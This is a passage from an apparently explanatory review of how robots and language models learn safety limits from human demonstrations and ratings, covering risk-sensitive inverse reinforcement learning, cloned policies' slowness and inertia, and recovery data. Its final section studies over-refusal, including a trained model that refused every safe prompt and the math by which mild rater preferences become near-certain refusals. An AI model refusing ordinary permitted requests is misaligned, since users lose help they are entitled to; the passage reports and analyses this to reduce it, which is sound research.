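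The ramp example shows how a tiny error can do so much damage. Suppose the reward for crossing safely rises by 1,000 units and the reward for tipping over falls by 99,000. At a 1 per cent risk, the average reward for crossing stays the same, because 0.99 × 1,000 equals 0.01 × 99,000. A person who believes the risk is 1 per cent would behave the same way under either set of rewards, so the learner cannot tell the two sets apart. But if the risk is actually 1.1 per cent, the change lowers the average by 100 units. Larger changes in the same proportion would lower it further, even though the difference in the odds is still only 0.1 percentage points.

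This is a worst case, and engineers can often exclude it. The learner in the table above was given the value of a safe crossing and had to estimate only the harm, so at a 1 per cent risk it overestimated the harm by a factor of only about four. Skalse and Abate say that restricting the possible rewards can get round their result, provided the true reward remains among them. If an engineer fixes the value of a safe crossing at the wrong number, the learned reward will still be wrong.

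### Estimating the odds a driver acts on

Instead of assuming that people are neutral towards risk, a learner can try to estimate their attitude. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, extended a method that Majumdar, Singh and colleagues had introduced for this purpose. It assumes that a person has in mind a set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible odds, called the *risk envelope*, and judges an uncertain cost $Z$ by the worst average that any of them gives:

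$$\rho(Z) = \max_{q \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_q[Z]$$

If the envelope contains only the true odds, the person is risk-neutral. If it contains every possible set of odds, the person prepares for the worst outcome, however unlikely it is.

A well-known example is *conditional value at risk*, the average loss over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. If $\alpha$ is one quarter, only the worst quarter of trips over the ramp counts. The robot ends up on its side in 1 in 25 of those trips, so the average loss is 40 units instead of 10. At this overall risk of 1 per cent, a person who uses conditional value at risk behaves just like someone who follows Tversky and Kahneman's curve. At a 90 per cent risk, the worst quarter consists entirely of accidents, so the first person treats the accident as certain, while the second gives it a weight of 77 per cent.

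When the costs are known, the learner estimates the envelope by starting with all possible odds and discarding those that the person's choices rule out. A worker who crosses the ramp to save 20 units, when tipping over costs 1,000, cannot be guarding against a risk above 2 per cent, so the learner can discard everything higher. A refusal shows only that the worker takes some risk of at least 2 per cent seriously, which leaves the upper end open. Singh and colleagues work out which odds to discard from the KKT conditions, which Chou and colleagues used to locate limits. They can also estimate the costs at the same time. For longer tasks they switch to maximum likelihood, which handles people's imperfect choices better but no longer guarantees that the estimated envelope contains the true one.

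They tested the longer version on ten people in a driving simulator. Each had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds the car ahead carried on, accelerated or braked, each with a 30 per cent probability, or changed lanes, with a 10 per cent probability. The drivers knew the four manoeuvres but not the odds. After each driver had practised for about a minute, the learner trained on one minute of their driving and then predicted the next.

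The risk-sensitive model predicted the gap to the car ahead better than a risk-neutral one for all ten drivers. Its error was 2.6 to 22.0 per cent lower, with an average reduction of 10.6 per cent. It also predicted relative forward speed better for nine of the ten. The improvement was largest for a driver who stayed about six car lengths back and, according to the model, acted as if the chance of braking were between 50 and 85 per cent. It was smallest for a driver who stayed about three lengths back and seemed close to risk-neutral. For the most cautious driver, the model did worse at four moments when the cars were far apart, which Singh and colleagues attribute to too little training data.

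One would expect this pattern if the model had captured real differences in caution, and the model was predicting driving it had not seen. But better predictions do not show that it found the right reason for the drivers' behaviour. Each driver saw only about 40 manoeuvres in a minute of training, so someone who acted as if braking were common may have been averse to risk or may just have misjudged the odds. The experiment also included no hidden rule, so it could not test whether the method distinguishes caution from obedience to a rule.

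The fitted penalties also suggest that a risk-neutral learner does not always exaggerate harm. For one cautious driver, the risk-neutral model put 2.5 times as much weight on the penalty for getting too close as the risk-sensitive model did, but for the driver who stayed furthest back, it put only half as much. A learner that adjusts several penalties at once can account for caution in more than one way.

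An envelope can also remain too wide to be useful. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that one participant's envelope in the original study covered almost every possible set of odds. Many demonstrations had repeated what earlier ones had shown. They propose picking the next disturbance by how likely it is to cut the envelope from a new direction, and in their experiments the estimates settled faster and varied less. Even a precise envelope applies only to the odds under which the person acted. If the car ahead starts to brake half as often, the learner needs a further assumption about how the driver's caution will change.

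### Options the person never considered

A worker may also go another way because they don't know the ramp is there, or because they settled on a route years ago and no longer think about it. A learner that assumes the worker compares routes on every trip will treat this as a rejection of the ramp.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing that the shop also sells a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The error is in the learner's *choice set*, the list of options it assumes the person compared. In an exponential model like Scobee and Sastry's, every extra option on the list lowers the probability of the choice the person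 made, so the learner has to explain why the person passed that option up.

Suppose a side door in the storeroom would save 2 units, and the learner starts with a 50 per cent probability that the door is forbidden. A worker who considered the door and was allowed to use it would ignore it on only 12 per cent of trips. If the learner assumes the worker considered the door, a single trip past it therefore raises the probability of a ban to 89 per cent. But if the worker never knew about the door, the probability should stay at 50 per cent. Allowing for a 20 per cent chance that the worker doesn't know about the door limits this error. The probability of a ban then never exceeds 83 per cent, however many trips the learner records, because a worker who doesn't know about the door would pass it every time.

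Freedman and colleagues compared five kinds of error about the choice set in four simulated grids containing lava. A simulated person chose the best route from their own list, and the learner interpreted it using a different list. The researchers then measured regret, the reward that the robot lost compared with a learner that had the correct list:

| The learner's mistake | Did the person consider the best option? | Mean regret |
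|---|---|---|
| Leaves out options the person had | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds options the person never had | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds options the person never had | No | 0.23 |
| Does both | No | 2.06 |

The mistakes did almost no harm on average when the person had considered the best option. They did more harm when the person had overlooked it, and the most when the learner also left out some of the person's real alternatives. Even then, the median regret was zero, as it was for every kind of mistake. The mean of 2.06 comes from 24 runs that included a loss of 24.7, so it reflects the severity of rare failures more than the typical loss.

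Those failures happen when the person's choice looks like the worst option on the learner's list. In one case, the person could choose only between two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The learner's list left out the rejected route but included others that were shorter and had less lava than the chosen one. The learner therefore inferred that the person wanted long routes and lava, when the person wanted to avoid both.

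Ignorance can make a boundary too loose as well as too tight, because someone who goes through a hazard without knowing a way to avoid it makes the hazard look acceptable. In a fifth grid, Freedman and colleagues simulated a person who considered only routes that ended at the goal, although a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal would have been better. The person walked through lava, and the learner's beliefs about the reward became badly wrong (regret 0.67).

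Freedman and colleagues also prove that errors about the list of options cancel out on average if the learner's and the person's lists are as likely to be swapped as not, and the person would make the same choice from either. Neither condition is likely to hold in a storeroom. A planner can list every route on the map, while workers know only some of them, so the errors are mostly in one direction. Their suggestion that engineers should err towards a long list may also not suit constraint inference, because each unused option is a candidate for a ban. They tested only simulated people whose lists were mostly random, so nobody knows how often real habits produce the severe cases.

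### When the correction is itself wrong

Modelling a person's bias clearly helps if the learner knows what the bias is. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that when the learner knows the bias, it sometimes makes rewards harder to infer and sometimes easier. An overcautious worker, for example, detours around small hazards that a risk-neutral worker would ignore, and so reveals where they are. When the learner instead assumed ordinary random error, its inferences worsened by much more than they differed from one bias to another. In one of their examples, a short-sighted person heads for a small nearby reward because they cannot see a larger one further off, and the learner concludes that the larger one is worth little.

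In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias from data, using demonstrations from similar tasks. They concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge, according to Hong, Bhatia and Dragan's *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022). Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise reports that learning the bias and the reward in separate steps ran into significant practical problems. These difficulties are unsurprising given Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

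Engineers will therefore have to work with corrections that are only partly right. Hong and colleagues asked whether a nearly correct model of the person gives a nearly correct reward, and proved two results with opposite implications. One is that, when actions are continuous, they can always construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes but whose true reward is very different from the one it infers. The construction is contrived, because this imaginary person deviates from the model only at the actions that appear in the recordings.

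The reassuring result is that the average squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the average gap between the assumed and actual behaviour. This result assumes that once an action becomes less attractive as some part of the reward grows, further growth in that part never makes the action more attractive again. Hong and colleagues think this assumption is natural for many biases, but they give a simple navigation problem where it fails.

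The bound can also be too loose to help. For false beliefs about the odds, it limits the gap in behaviour to $2|A|R_{\max}\Delta/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward, $\gamma$ now the discount rate and $\Delta$ the total error in the odds. With four actions, rewards of up to 1 and a discount rate of 0.99, mistaking a 1 per cent risk for 4 per cent gives a limit of 4,800, which is far too high to be useful.

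Hong and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging than the bound. In simulated grids and a lunar landing game, the error in the inferred reward shrank steadily as the learner's model approached the actual behaviour. They also recorded ten people playing the landing game, who generally failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these players and mixed it, in growing proportions, into a model of near-perfect play. The learner inferred the landing pad's location more accurately as the human share grew.

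But every step in that experiment moved the model towards the truth, and the learner had only one number to infer. Hong and colleagues simulated false beliefs about how things move, short-sightedness and inexperience, but not risk aversion. Skalse and Abate also object to how Hong and colleagues measure error, since two rewards can be numerically close and still rank all behaviours in opposite orders. The two groups reach different conclusions largely because they study different situations. An engineer who has a roughly accurate model of the person and needs one unknown quantity is closer to Hong and colleagues' experiments, while one who hopes to recover everything the person cares about faces Skalse and Abate's worst case.

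Neither group tested a correction for a bias that the person doesn't have. On the ramp, such a correction is more dangerous than omitting a needed one, which makes the robot refuse some good shortcuts. Suppose a worker weighs the odds correctly and accepts a 1 per cent risk of tipping over only to save more than 10 units. An engineer who assumes Tversky and Kahneman's curve will put the harm of tipping over at about 250 units instead of 1,000. The robot will then take the same risk to save 3 units, which the worker would refuse to do. Even the direction of the bias is hard to know in advance, since Nagengast and colleagues found mostly caution in one movement task and mostly risk-seeking in another.

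## What imitation copies: slow pace, hesitation and missing near-failures

An engineer who would rather not model the worker's motives can use behaviour cloning, which copies the worker's actions. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, set out the training problem. Without the navigation command that their cars also receive, it is

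$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i \ell\big(\pi_\theta(o_i),\, a_i\big)$$

Here $o_i$ is the observation at one recorded moment, such as a camera image, and $a_i$ is the demonstrated action. A neural network with adjustable weights $\theta$ predicts the action $\pi_\theta(o_i)$, and $\ell$ measures how far that prediction is from $a_i$. The sum contains no term for harm, so a steering error of 2 degrees on an open floor counts as much as the same error beside the loading dock.

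This calculation doesn't estimate a limit either. Suppose the worker passes the shelf at distances from 40 to 90 centimetres, averaging 60. Most constraint methods would put the limit at 40. But a policy that minimises squared error does best by predicting the average action, so if the camera images look alike on every trip, the robot passes at about 60. Averaging is also dangerous if the worker steers left around a box on half the trips and right on the other half, because the average action leads straight into the box. Many newer robot policies avoid this by learning the full distribution of demonstrated actions and sampling one from it.

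The robot's boundary exists only in its behaviour, so the engineer can't look it up. When the trolley leaves a 30-centimetre gap, the network still outputs a steering command, even though training never scored any command in a gap that size. The robot may stop, squeeze through or hit the trolley, and the engineer has to run it to find out.

### Slow hands

People work more slowly by remote control than by hand. *SPEEDTUNING* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from ALOHA, a widely used remote-control rig with two robot arms. Operators need over 15 seconds to cut tape and attach it to a box, and over 22 seconds to fit a shoe onto a foot. By hand, people can do either task in under 5 seconds.

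A cloned policy copies this pace because it predicts the next small movement at fixed intervals. If the operator moved 1 centimetre every twentieth of a second, the robot will too. If the operator stopped for two seconds to work out where the gripper was, the recording contains 40 examples of a robot in that position doing nothing.

A speed limit learned this way is too low wherever a faster movement would be just as safe. Slowness can also cause failures. In *DemoSpeedup*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) had a robot scan bags on a conveyor belt and then doubled the belt's speed. Two policies cloned from the original demonstrations succeeded in 2 and 7 of 30 trials. The same two kinds of policy succeeded in 16 and 27 when trained on accelerated demonstrations.

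### Caution or a clumsy interface

Operators may be slow because they fear breaking something or because the equipment makes fast work difficult. Guo and colleagues mostly blame the equipment. They observed that even operators with more than 100 hours of practice could not work as fluently through a robot as with their own hands. They point to blocked views, a missing sense of touch, delays, and differences between human and robot arms.

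Li, Liu and Zhao (2026) provide some support for this in *Faster Imitation by Re-timing Demonstrations Within the Controller Limit*. They examined demonstrations of simulated tasks, where human operators could not damage anything but still used only a third to two thirds of the movement the controller allowed in each step. A machine-generated policy used nearly all of it. The operators were also about as slow in open space as near the object. Someone who was slow mainly for fear of an accident should have sped up when nothing was close.

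*Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses both remote-controlled demonstrations and handheld ones, in which a person carries the gripper and no robot arm takes part. A model trained on both predicted how fast handheld demonstrators would have moved along the remote operators' paths. The predicted speed was 1.57 times the original near grasps and releases, and 1.28 times elsewhere. Objects are just as easy to drop with a handheld gripper, so much of the hesitation around a grasp probably comes from the remote-control interface. Caution may still explain some of it, because remote operators could crash an expensive arm into the table and handheld demonstrators couldn't. A cleaner test would keep the operators and controls the same and vary only the consequences of a mistake, for example by replacing a plastic cup with a glass one.

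The cause of the operator's slowness matters because the robot does not work through the operator's interface. A robot with a camera on its wrist does not need to move slowly to make up for the operator's poor view, but it may still need to move slowly to keep a glass from tipping over.

### Borrowing a faster pace

Training only on the fastest demonstrations to correct a slow pace can make a policy slower and less reliable. Moon and colleagues tried this with 412 handheld demonstrations of stacking three cups. A policy trained on all of them succeeded in 29 of 30 trials and took 6.02 seconds on average. A policy trained on the shortest quarter succeeded in only 9, and its successes averaged 7.14 seconds.

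The shortest quarter contained only 98 demonstrations, so lack of data is a likely cause. But filtering for speed also helped little with far more data. The researchers kept the fastest 16,609 of 74,546 episodes from DROID, a large public collection of remote-controlled demonstrations. These episodes were 1.5 times as fast as the full collection, yet the resulting policy ran only 1.07 times faster. One possible reason is that some episodes are fast because their tasks are easy, so the filter selects easy tasks as well as quick operators.

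Moon and colleagues' method keeps every demonstrated path and changes only its timing. Their model predicts a range of speeds at which demonstrators would cover a 32-centimetre stretch of path, given the camera images along it and the task instruction. Each training demonstration has a label that places it in the slower or the faster group, so the researchers can give the model a slow demonstration with the fast label, choose a speed from the predicted range, and retime the recording to match. Pauses disappear because the new timing advances only with movement.

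For the cups, the fast group was the same quarter of handheld demonstrations that had failed when used alone for training. This time, the new policy learned only its pace from that group and learned its movements from all 412 demonstrations. It took 4.40 seconds at the median predicted pace. At the 95th percentile it took 3.50 seconds and succeeded in 29 of 30 trials, as often as the original policy. At the 99th it took 3.25 seconds and succeeded in 28.

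The percentile lets an engineer set boldness explicitly, which plain cloning does not. But the model can only reproduce speeds that some demonstrator has shown. If everyone in the fast group slows down at the same harmless spot, the robot will too.

### Deciding where to slow down

Speeding up a whole demonstration by the same factor often fails because some moments need more care than others. Researchers have tried several ways to find those moments.

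DemoSpeedup trains a policy on the original recordings and samples many actions from it at each moment. If the actions agree, it treats the moment as needing precision and speeds it up less. *SAIL* (Arachchige, Chen and colleagues, 2025) slows the robot during complicated movements and when its gripper is about to open or close. SpeedTuning, by Yuan and colleagues, finds the right speeds by trial and error. A second policy sets the speed of the cloned actions and is rewarded both for speed and for completing the task. In one task, the robot ran at twice the original speed while grasping the tag of a swinging tea bag and at four times the original speed while throwing the bag away. *EgoSpeedUp* (Oh, Domae and Yagi, 2026) takes the pace from videos of people doing the task by hand. It divides the videos and the robot recordings into phases, such as approach and grasp, and compares how long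 each phase lasts.

| System | Sign that the robot should slow down | Reported speed-up | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, DemoSpeedup | Sampled actions agree | About 2 times on average, up to 3 | 82% in simulation with one type of policy, up from 77% |
| Arachchige and colleagues, SAIL | Complicated motion, or a change of grip | Up to 4 times in simulation, 3.2 on real robots | Above a uniformly accelerated policy on 6 of 7 real tasks |
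| Yuan and colleagues, SpeedTuning | Faster attempts failed | More than 2.4 times on six tasks | Above uniform acceleration at similar speeds |
| Oh and colleagues, EgoSpeedUp | People's hands take longer | 1.58 times over two real tasks | 33 of 40 trials, up from 23 |

The tasks, robots and baselines differ, so the table is not a ranking. SAIL, for example, beat the uniformly accelerated policy at stacking cups even though it succeeded only 4 times in 10.

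Oh and colleagues tested several systems on the same robot. DemoSpeedup, set to speed up precise moments twofold and others fourfold, succeeded in 16 of 40 trials, compared with 23 for the unaccelerated policy. EgoSpeedUp did better by treating the two tasks differently. It cut the time for straightening a rope from 14.76 to 5.60 seconds, and successes rose from 12 to 16 of 20. A quick swing helps straighten a rope, so the operators' slowness had been a handicap in this task. For moving a block with a small tower on top, the time fell only from 14.48 to 12.89 seconds, but successes rose from 11 to 17.

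Human pace may not explain the whole gain. When Oh and colleagues used the median of the human timings instead of the mean, the average completion time changed by 0.18 seconds, but success fell by 20 percentage points. With 40 trials per version, chance could explain much of that drop.

The robot did not copy human pace exactly, either. The human videos ran at about 20 frames a second and the robot recordings at about 10, and the method compares frame counts. A phase that takes a person 1 second and the robot 4 seconds fills 20 frames in one recording and 40 in the other. The method therefore doubles the robot's speed instead of quadrupling it, so the robot takes 2 seconds. Oh and colleagues acknowledge this constant scaling, but it made the robot's speed depend partly on the recording equipment.

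The other signs have weaknesses too. Agreement between actions can reflect habit as well as precision. If every worker learned the same slow, wide swing around a shelf, DemoSpeedup would classify the swing as delicate work. SAIL's rules could miss a close pass that involves a simple movement and no change of grip. SpeedTuning can reveal that a slow movement was unnecessary, which watching alone would not show, but it learns only from the failures that its reward counts. If a robot startles a bystander but pours the almonds correctly, the reward still counts the attempt as a success.

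Li and colleagues question whether these methods address the right problem. Accelerated policies often collapse at two to three times the demonstrated speed. In their simulations, much of the collapse had a mechanical cause, so it may not show that the operators were slow for good reason. The controller could move the arm at most 5 centimetres per step along each axis. Merging three recorded steps of 2 centimetres requires a 6-centimetre move, so the arm stops 1 centimetre short of its position in the training example. On a can-moving task, a policy trained at the original speed succeeded in 92 per cent of trials. Uniform acceleration by factors of 1.5, 2 and 3 reduced this to 87, 60 and 1 per cent, while the share of impossible commands was 30, 60 and 72 per cent.

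The proposed remedy merges steps only while the total stays within the controller's limit. Merging at most two steps at a time gave 96 per cent success on the can task and matched or exceeded the original success rate on the other three tasks. With a larger pretrained policy, however, merging up to four steps lowered success from 87 to 71 per cent. The rule also speeds up the robot wherever the operator moved more slowly than the controller allows, so if an operator crept past a glass on purpose, the rule could speed the robot up most there.

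Moon and colleagues found a similar mechanical problem without speeding up the demonstrations. A policy trained on the recorded timing folded a towel in 4 of 30 trials with a standard controller and in 29 of 30 with a controller that planned around the robot's physical limits. A failed trial at high speed is therefore weak evidence that the task itself requires slow, careful movement.

### Cars that stop and do not restart

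Cloned driving policies can also hesitate even when nobody hesitated in the demonstrations. For example, a car that stops at a red light may stay stopped after the light turns green. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem.

The cause is that recordings of a waiting car consist almost entirely of frames in which the car stays stopped. Suppose a car waits 30 seconds at a light and the system records 10 frames a second. In about 299 of those 300 frames, the car is stopped and is not about to move. A network that learns "if the speed is zero, do not accelerate" is right in more than 99 per cent of them without using the colour of the light. Engineers can't simply remove speed from the network's inputs, because the network needs it to decide whether to accelerate or brake.

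The learner looks timid, but it has not copied anyone's caution. In the recordings, the red light causes both the low speed and the lack of acceleration, and the learner has treated the low speed as the cause of the lack of acceleration. A car with this inertia problem can stay stopped on an empty road, whereas a cautious driver waits longer when a hazard is near and sets off when it has gone. The demonstrator in Codevilla and colleagues' experiments was also a program rather than a nervous person. It had the exact position of every car and pedestrian, drove at 35 kilometres an hour on straight roads, and slowed or stopped according to fixed distances.

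Codevilla and colleagues trained policies on between 2 and 100 hours of recorded driving, and the car got stuck in a larger share of test drives as the amount of data grew. In most conditions, 10 hours gave the best overall results. Most of the extra driving repeated common situations, including waiting, and added few examples of the rarer ones.

They reduced the problem by making the network estimate the car's speed from the camera image as a side task, which made it more likely to use visual cues such as traffic lights and free road ahead. In an unfamiliar town with new weather, the success rate rose from 66 to 90 per cent on empty roads and from 13 to 24 per cent in dense traffic, but some cars still got stuck.

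Chance in training can also produce an overcautious car. Codevilla and colleagues trained two driving policies on the same 10 hours of data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights and the order of the examples. One policy crashed more often, while the other ran out of time more often because it tended to stop even when there was no danger. An engineer who saw only the second policy might have blamed its stops on a timid demonstrator.

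Counting only crashes would favour a car that stops too much. Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, therefore measured both crashes and excessive stopping on 100 simulated driving tasks. They counted a car as stuck if it was almost stationary for at least the final 15 seconds before time ran out.

| Driving policy | Stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|
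| Constant speed | 0% | 71% |
| Existing imitation method | 40% | 25% |
| Samsami and colleagues' method | 6% | 14% |
| The same method with tangled factors | 77% | 4% |

The method compresses the scene into 128 factors, each ideally describing one thing, and keeps only those whose past values help predict the car's future speed. Two factors passed, and both were related to the surrounding cars, especially the one in front. The policy in the last row, which uses factors that each mix different things together, had the fewest collisions because it rarely moved.

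The full method reduced both errors, so the existing imitation policy's results did not simply reflect a cautious trade-off between getting stuck and colliding. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the separation into clear factors. A version that kept all 128 factors got stuck in 4 per cent of tasks and collided in 18 per cent, a combined error rate almost as low as the full method's. Selecting the causes helped more when the researchers adapted the policies to a new town with only 100 examples, where the combined error rate was 29 per cent with selection and 38 per cent without.

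The same kind of false correlation can make a car too bold. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) describe how a network that receives the car's recent movements may learn to stop at a stop sign only when the car is already slowing down. This works in the recordings, where the expert has begun to brake, but when the network drives, nobody brakes first, so the car never stops. Bansal and colleagues hid the past movements in half of the training examples, which forced the network to use the scene to decide when to stop.

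### The recoveries that careful driving leaves out

Cloned policies also become too loose because careful people rarely come close to failure. Suppose two storeroom workers have steering errors with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. One aims to pass the shelf at 27 centimetres and the other at 35. In 1,000 passes, the first comes within 10 centimetres of the shelf about 45 times, and the second about 6 times. The second worker is safer, but recordings of that worker contain far fewer examples of how to steer away from a shelf that is too close.

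The robot needs those examples because it makes errors. A small steering error takes it slightly off the demonstrated paths, where its predictions are less reliable, and the next error may take it further. If it has a 1 per cent chance each second of drifting somewhere unfamiliar, it has about a 45 per cent chance of doing so during a one-minute trip. A robot that learns from a worker's wide margin can therefore keep well away from the shelf on most trips but behave unpredictably once it gets close.

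Bansal and colleagues at the self-driving company Waymo trained a policy by pure imitation on 30 million examples from expert drivers, equivalent to about 60 days of continuous driving. The examples included no real collisions. Even with this much data, the policy got stuck behind a car parked on a narrow street, or hit it, when it could have edged past.

Bansal and colleagues created the missing situations artificially. Starting from a recorded path, they moved the car's position at the midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to the original destination. The network learned from these examples how to return after a deviation. Some of the altered paths ran off the road or into other vehicles, and the researchers deliberately kept them. They penalised such outcomes during training, for instance according to how far the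 car's predicted position overlapped with other objects. They gave each altered example one tenth the weight of a real one so that the car would not learn to swerve for no reason. With these and other additions, the system drove a real car past stop signs and through turns.

Codevilla and colleagues instead obtained examples of recovery by adding noise to their programmed driver's controls, so that it visited a wider range of situations. This is easy in a simulator but harder to justify with a person in a real car.

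Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, let the policy make its own mistakes in simulation. Their training objective adds reinforcement learning to imitation:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

The first term is the reward $R$ that the policy collects as it drives, with later rewards discounted by $\gamma$. The second term grows as the policy gives a higher probability to the actions in the human recordings $D$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Both terms guide the policy in familiar situations, but the reward is the main guide in situations that human drivers rarely got into.

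Lu and colleagues, also at Waymo, used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, split into ten-second segments. A separate model rated each segment by how likely Waymo's existing planner was to have a collision or near miss. Imitation alone did well on easy segments that resembled much of the data. On the hardest segments, combining imitation with reinforcement learning led to over 38 per cent fewer collisions and departures from the road than imitation alone. The combination also did better than reinforcement learning alone, which produced more swerving and abrupt acceleration.

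Hard cases alone were not enough. When Lu and colleagues trained the imitation policy on only the hardest 1 per cent of pieces, it did much worse than with the full data. Moon and colleagues saw a similar drop when they trained their policy on only the fastest quarter of its demonstrations. The combined method still worked well when trained on that 1 per cent, because it did not rely on the demonstrations to learn what counts as a failure.

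The reward also contains a safety margin that an engineer chose. For a car at a distance of $d$ metres from the nearest vehicle, the collision part is

$$R_{\text{collision}} = \min(d - 1,\; 0)$$

The policy loses no reward when it stays at least a metre from other objects, but it loses 0.4 per step at 60 centimetres. A similar penalty begins one metre inside the edge of the road. On a narrow street, human drivers may safely pass parked cars at 50 centimetres. The imitation term then favours passing this closely, while the reward penalises it, and the weight $\lambda$ influences which prevails. Part of the margin that was implicit in the drivers' habits is now a number that engineers can inspect and change, although the one-metre default can be too tight or too loose.

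The simulation limits what the 38 per cent figure can show. Other road users repeated their recorded movements whatever the policy did, so if the policy's car cut in front of another, the two might collide when a real driver would have braked. The failure count also leaves out near misses. A car that passed another at 5 centimetres lost reward in training, but the test counted a failure only if the car touched something or left the road.

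## What safety labels contain and how they become refusals

Waymo's engineers could write a one-metre margin into the reward because the distance between two cars can be measured. A language model's answer has no measurable distance from harm, so developers ask people to judge answers and train the model on their judgments. The resulting boundary separates the requests the model answers from those it refuses. A boundary that is too tight causes *over-refusal*, which means refusing requests that the model should answer under its own policy. A standard example is a question about how to kill a Python process. The user wants to stop a computer program, but an overcautious model may refuse because of the word "kill".

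### From a rating to a refusal

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes three training stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers, then train a reward model on raters' comparisons. Finally, they train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the first-stage model.

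The last stage can turn a mild preference into a near-certain refusal. If the model can only refuse or answer, training settles at

$$\frac{\pi(\text{refuse})}{\pi(\text{answer})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{refuse})}{\pi_0(\text{answer})}\; e^{(r_{\text{refuse}}-r_{\text{answer}})/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the first-stage model, $r$ is the learned reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the first-stage model refuses a borderline request half the time, and raters prefer the refusal three times in four. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward gap then triples the odds of refusal when $\beta$ is 1, so the model refuses 75 per cent of the time, just as often as the raters preferred it. With $\beta$ at 0.5 it refuses 90 per cent of the time, and with $\beta$ at 0.25 it refuses 99 per cent of the time. A quarter of the votes went to the answer, but users would almost never see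 one.

Caution can enter when raters compare responses. Unlike the storeroom worker, who spends extra time going round the ramp, a rater who ranks a needless refusal above a useful answer loses nothing, because somebody else wanted the answer. But if the rater approves an answer that turns out to be harmful, whoever audits the labels may complain. A rater who sees even a 1 per cent chance of harm therefore has a reason to choose the refusal, although the person asking might gladly accept that risk. This is an argument from incentives, and none of the studies in this section measured how strongly those incentives affect raters.

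Collecting more labels does not remove a bias that many raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that stress could shift many raters' judgments in the same direction. They propose a way to test this but have no data yet, and most of the public evidence of strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, not from people who rank answers. As an illustration, suppose a quarter of the labels come from strained raters who choose the refusal nine times in ten, while the other raters choose it half the time. The labels will then favour refusal about 60 per cent of the time, however many the developer collects.

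A reward model can mix raters' other preferences with a safety rule. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) gave simulated raters the same forbidden regions but different goals. In one task, the majority wanted a simulated runner to aim for a speed of 0, while the minority wanted a speed of 5. The majority supplied ten times as much data. The reward model correctly scored safe runs above unsafe ones, but it also over-rewarded runs that suited the majority. A developer who treated its scores as a measure of safety would therefore train the runner to barely move.

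Lin and Brown's remedy learns a range of behaviours from the crowd, then trains a second policy to choose among them using only the new task's reward. This greatly reduced safety violations in their simulations. But the method assumes that what the raters have in common is real safety. If every rater were too cautious in the same way, it would have no basis for classing that caution as a matter of taste.

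### A reward model that had seen too few bad refusals

An early experiment at OpenAI shows that careful ratings can still produce an extremely cautious model. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) worry that raters without precise instructions fall back on personal biases, which can make a model overcautious or judgmental. In one of their experiments, some raters favoured answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries.

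The raters who supplied Mu and colleagues' main safety data had detailed guidelines and several months of practice on similar prompts. For each prompt, they collected four answers and rated each from 1 to 7. If the policy called for a refusal, a short and polite one received a 7, a rambling one received less, and an answer with forbidden content received a 1. The first model that Mu and colleagues trained on these ratings refused every safe prompt in their evaluation.

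They traced the problem to how the answers were chosen. The instructions asked raters to collect varied answers but did not say how many safe prompts should include a refusal among their answers, and only about a third did. The reward model's training data therefore contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones, and the model learned to score refusals of safe prompts almost as highly as helpful answers. The safety comparisons made up only about 1 per cent of that data.

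This could have happened even if no rater had preferred a needless refusal. Just as the storeroom recordings showed nobody turning back from the dock edge, these ratings included too few needless refusals for raters to mark down. Mu and colleagues corrected this by replacing one of the weaker answers to each safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. A model trained on the corrected data refused about 15 per cent of safe prompts. Most of the original over-refusal therefore came from which answers the raters saw, not how they judged them.

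### Rules in place of ratings

Mu and colleagues' alternative, *rule-based rewards*, leaves less to the rater's discretion. The policy's authors first decide which requests the model should answer, which it should refuse firmly and which it should decline with sympathy. They then break good behaviour into *propositions*, which are yes-or-no statements such as "the answer contains a short apology" or "the answer criticises the user". A second language model, the grader, estimates the probability $\phi_i(p,c)$ that proposition $i$ is true of answer $c$ to prompt $p$. The total reward is

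$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

where $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness and $w_i$ is the weight of each proposition.

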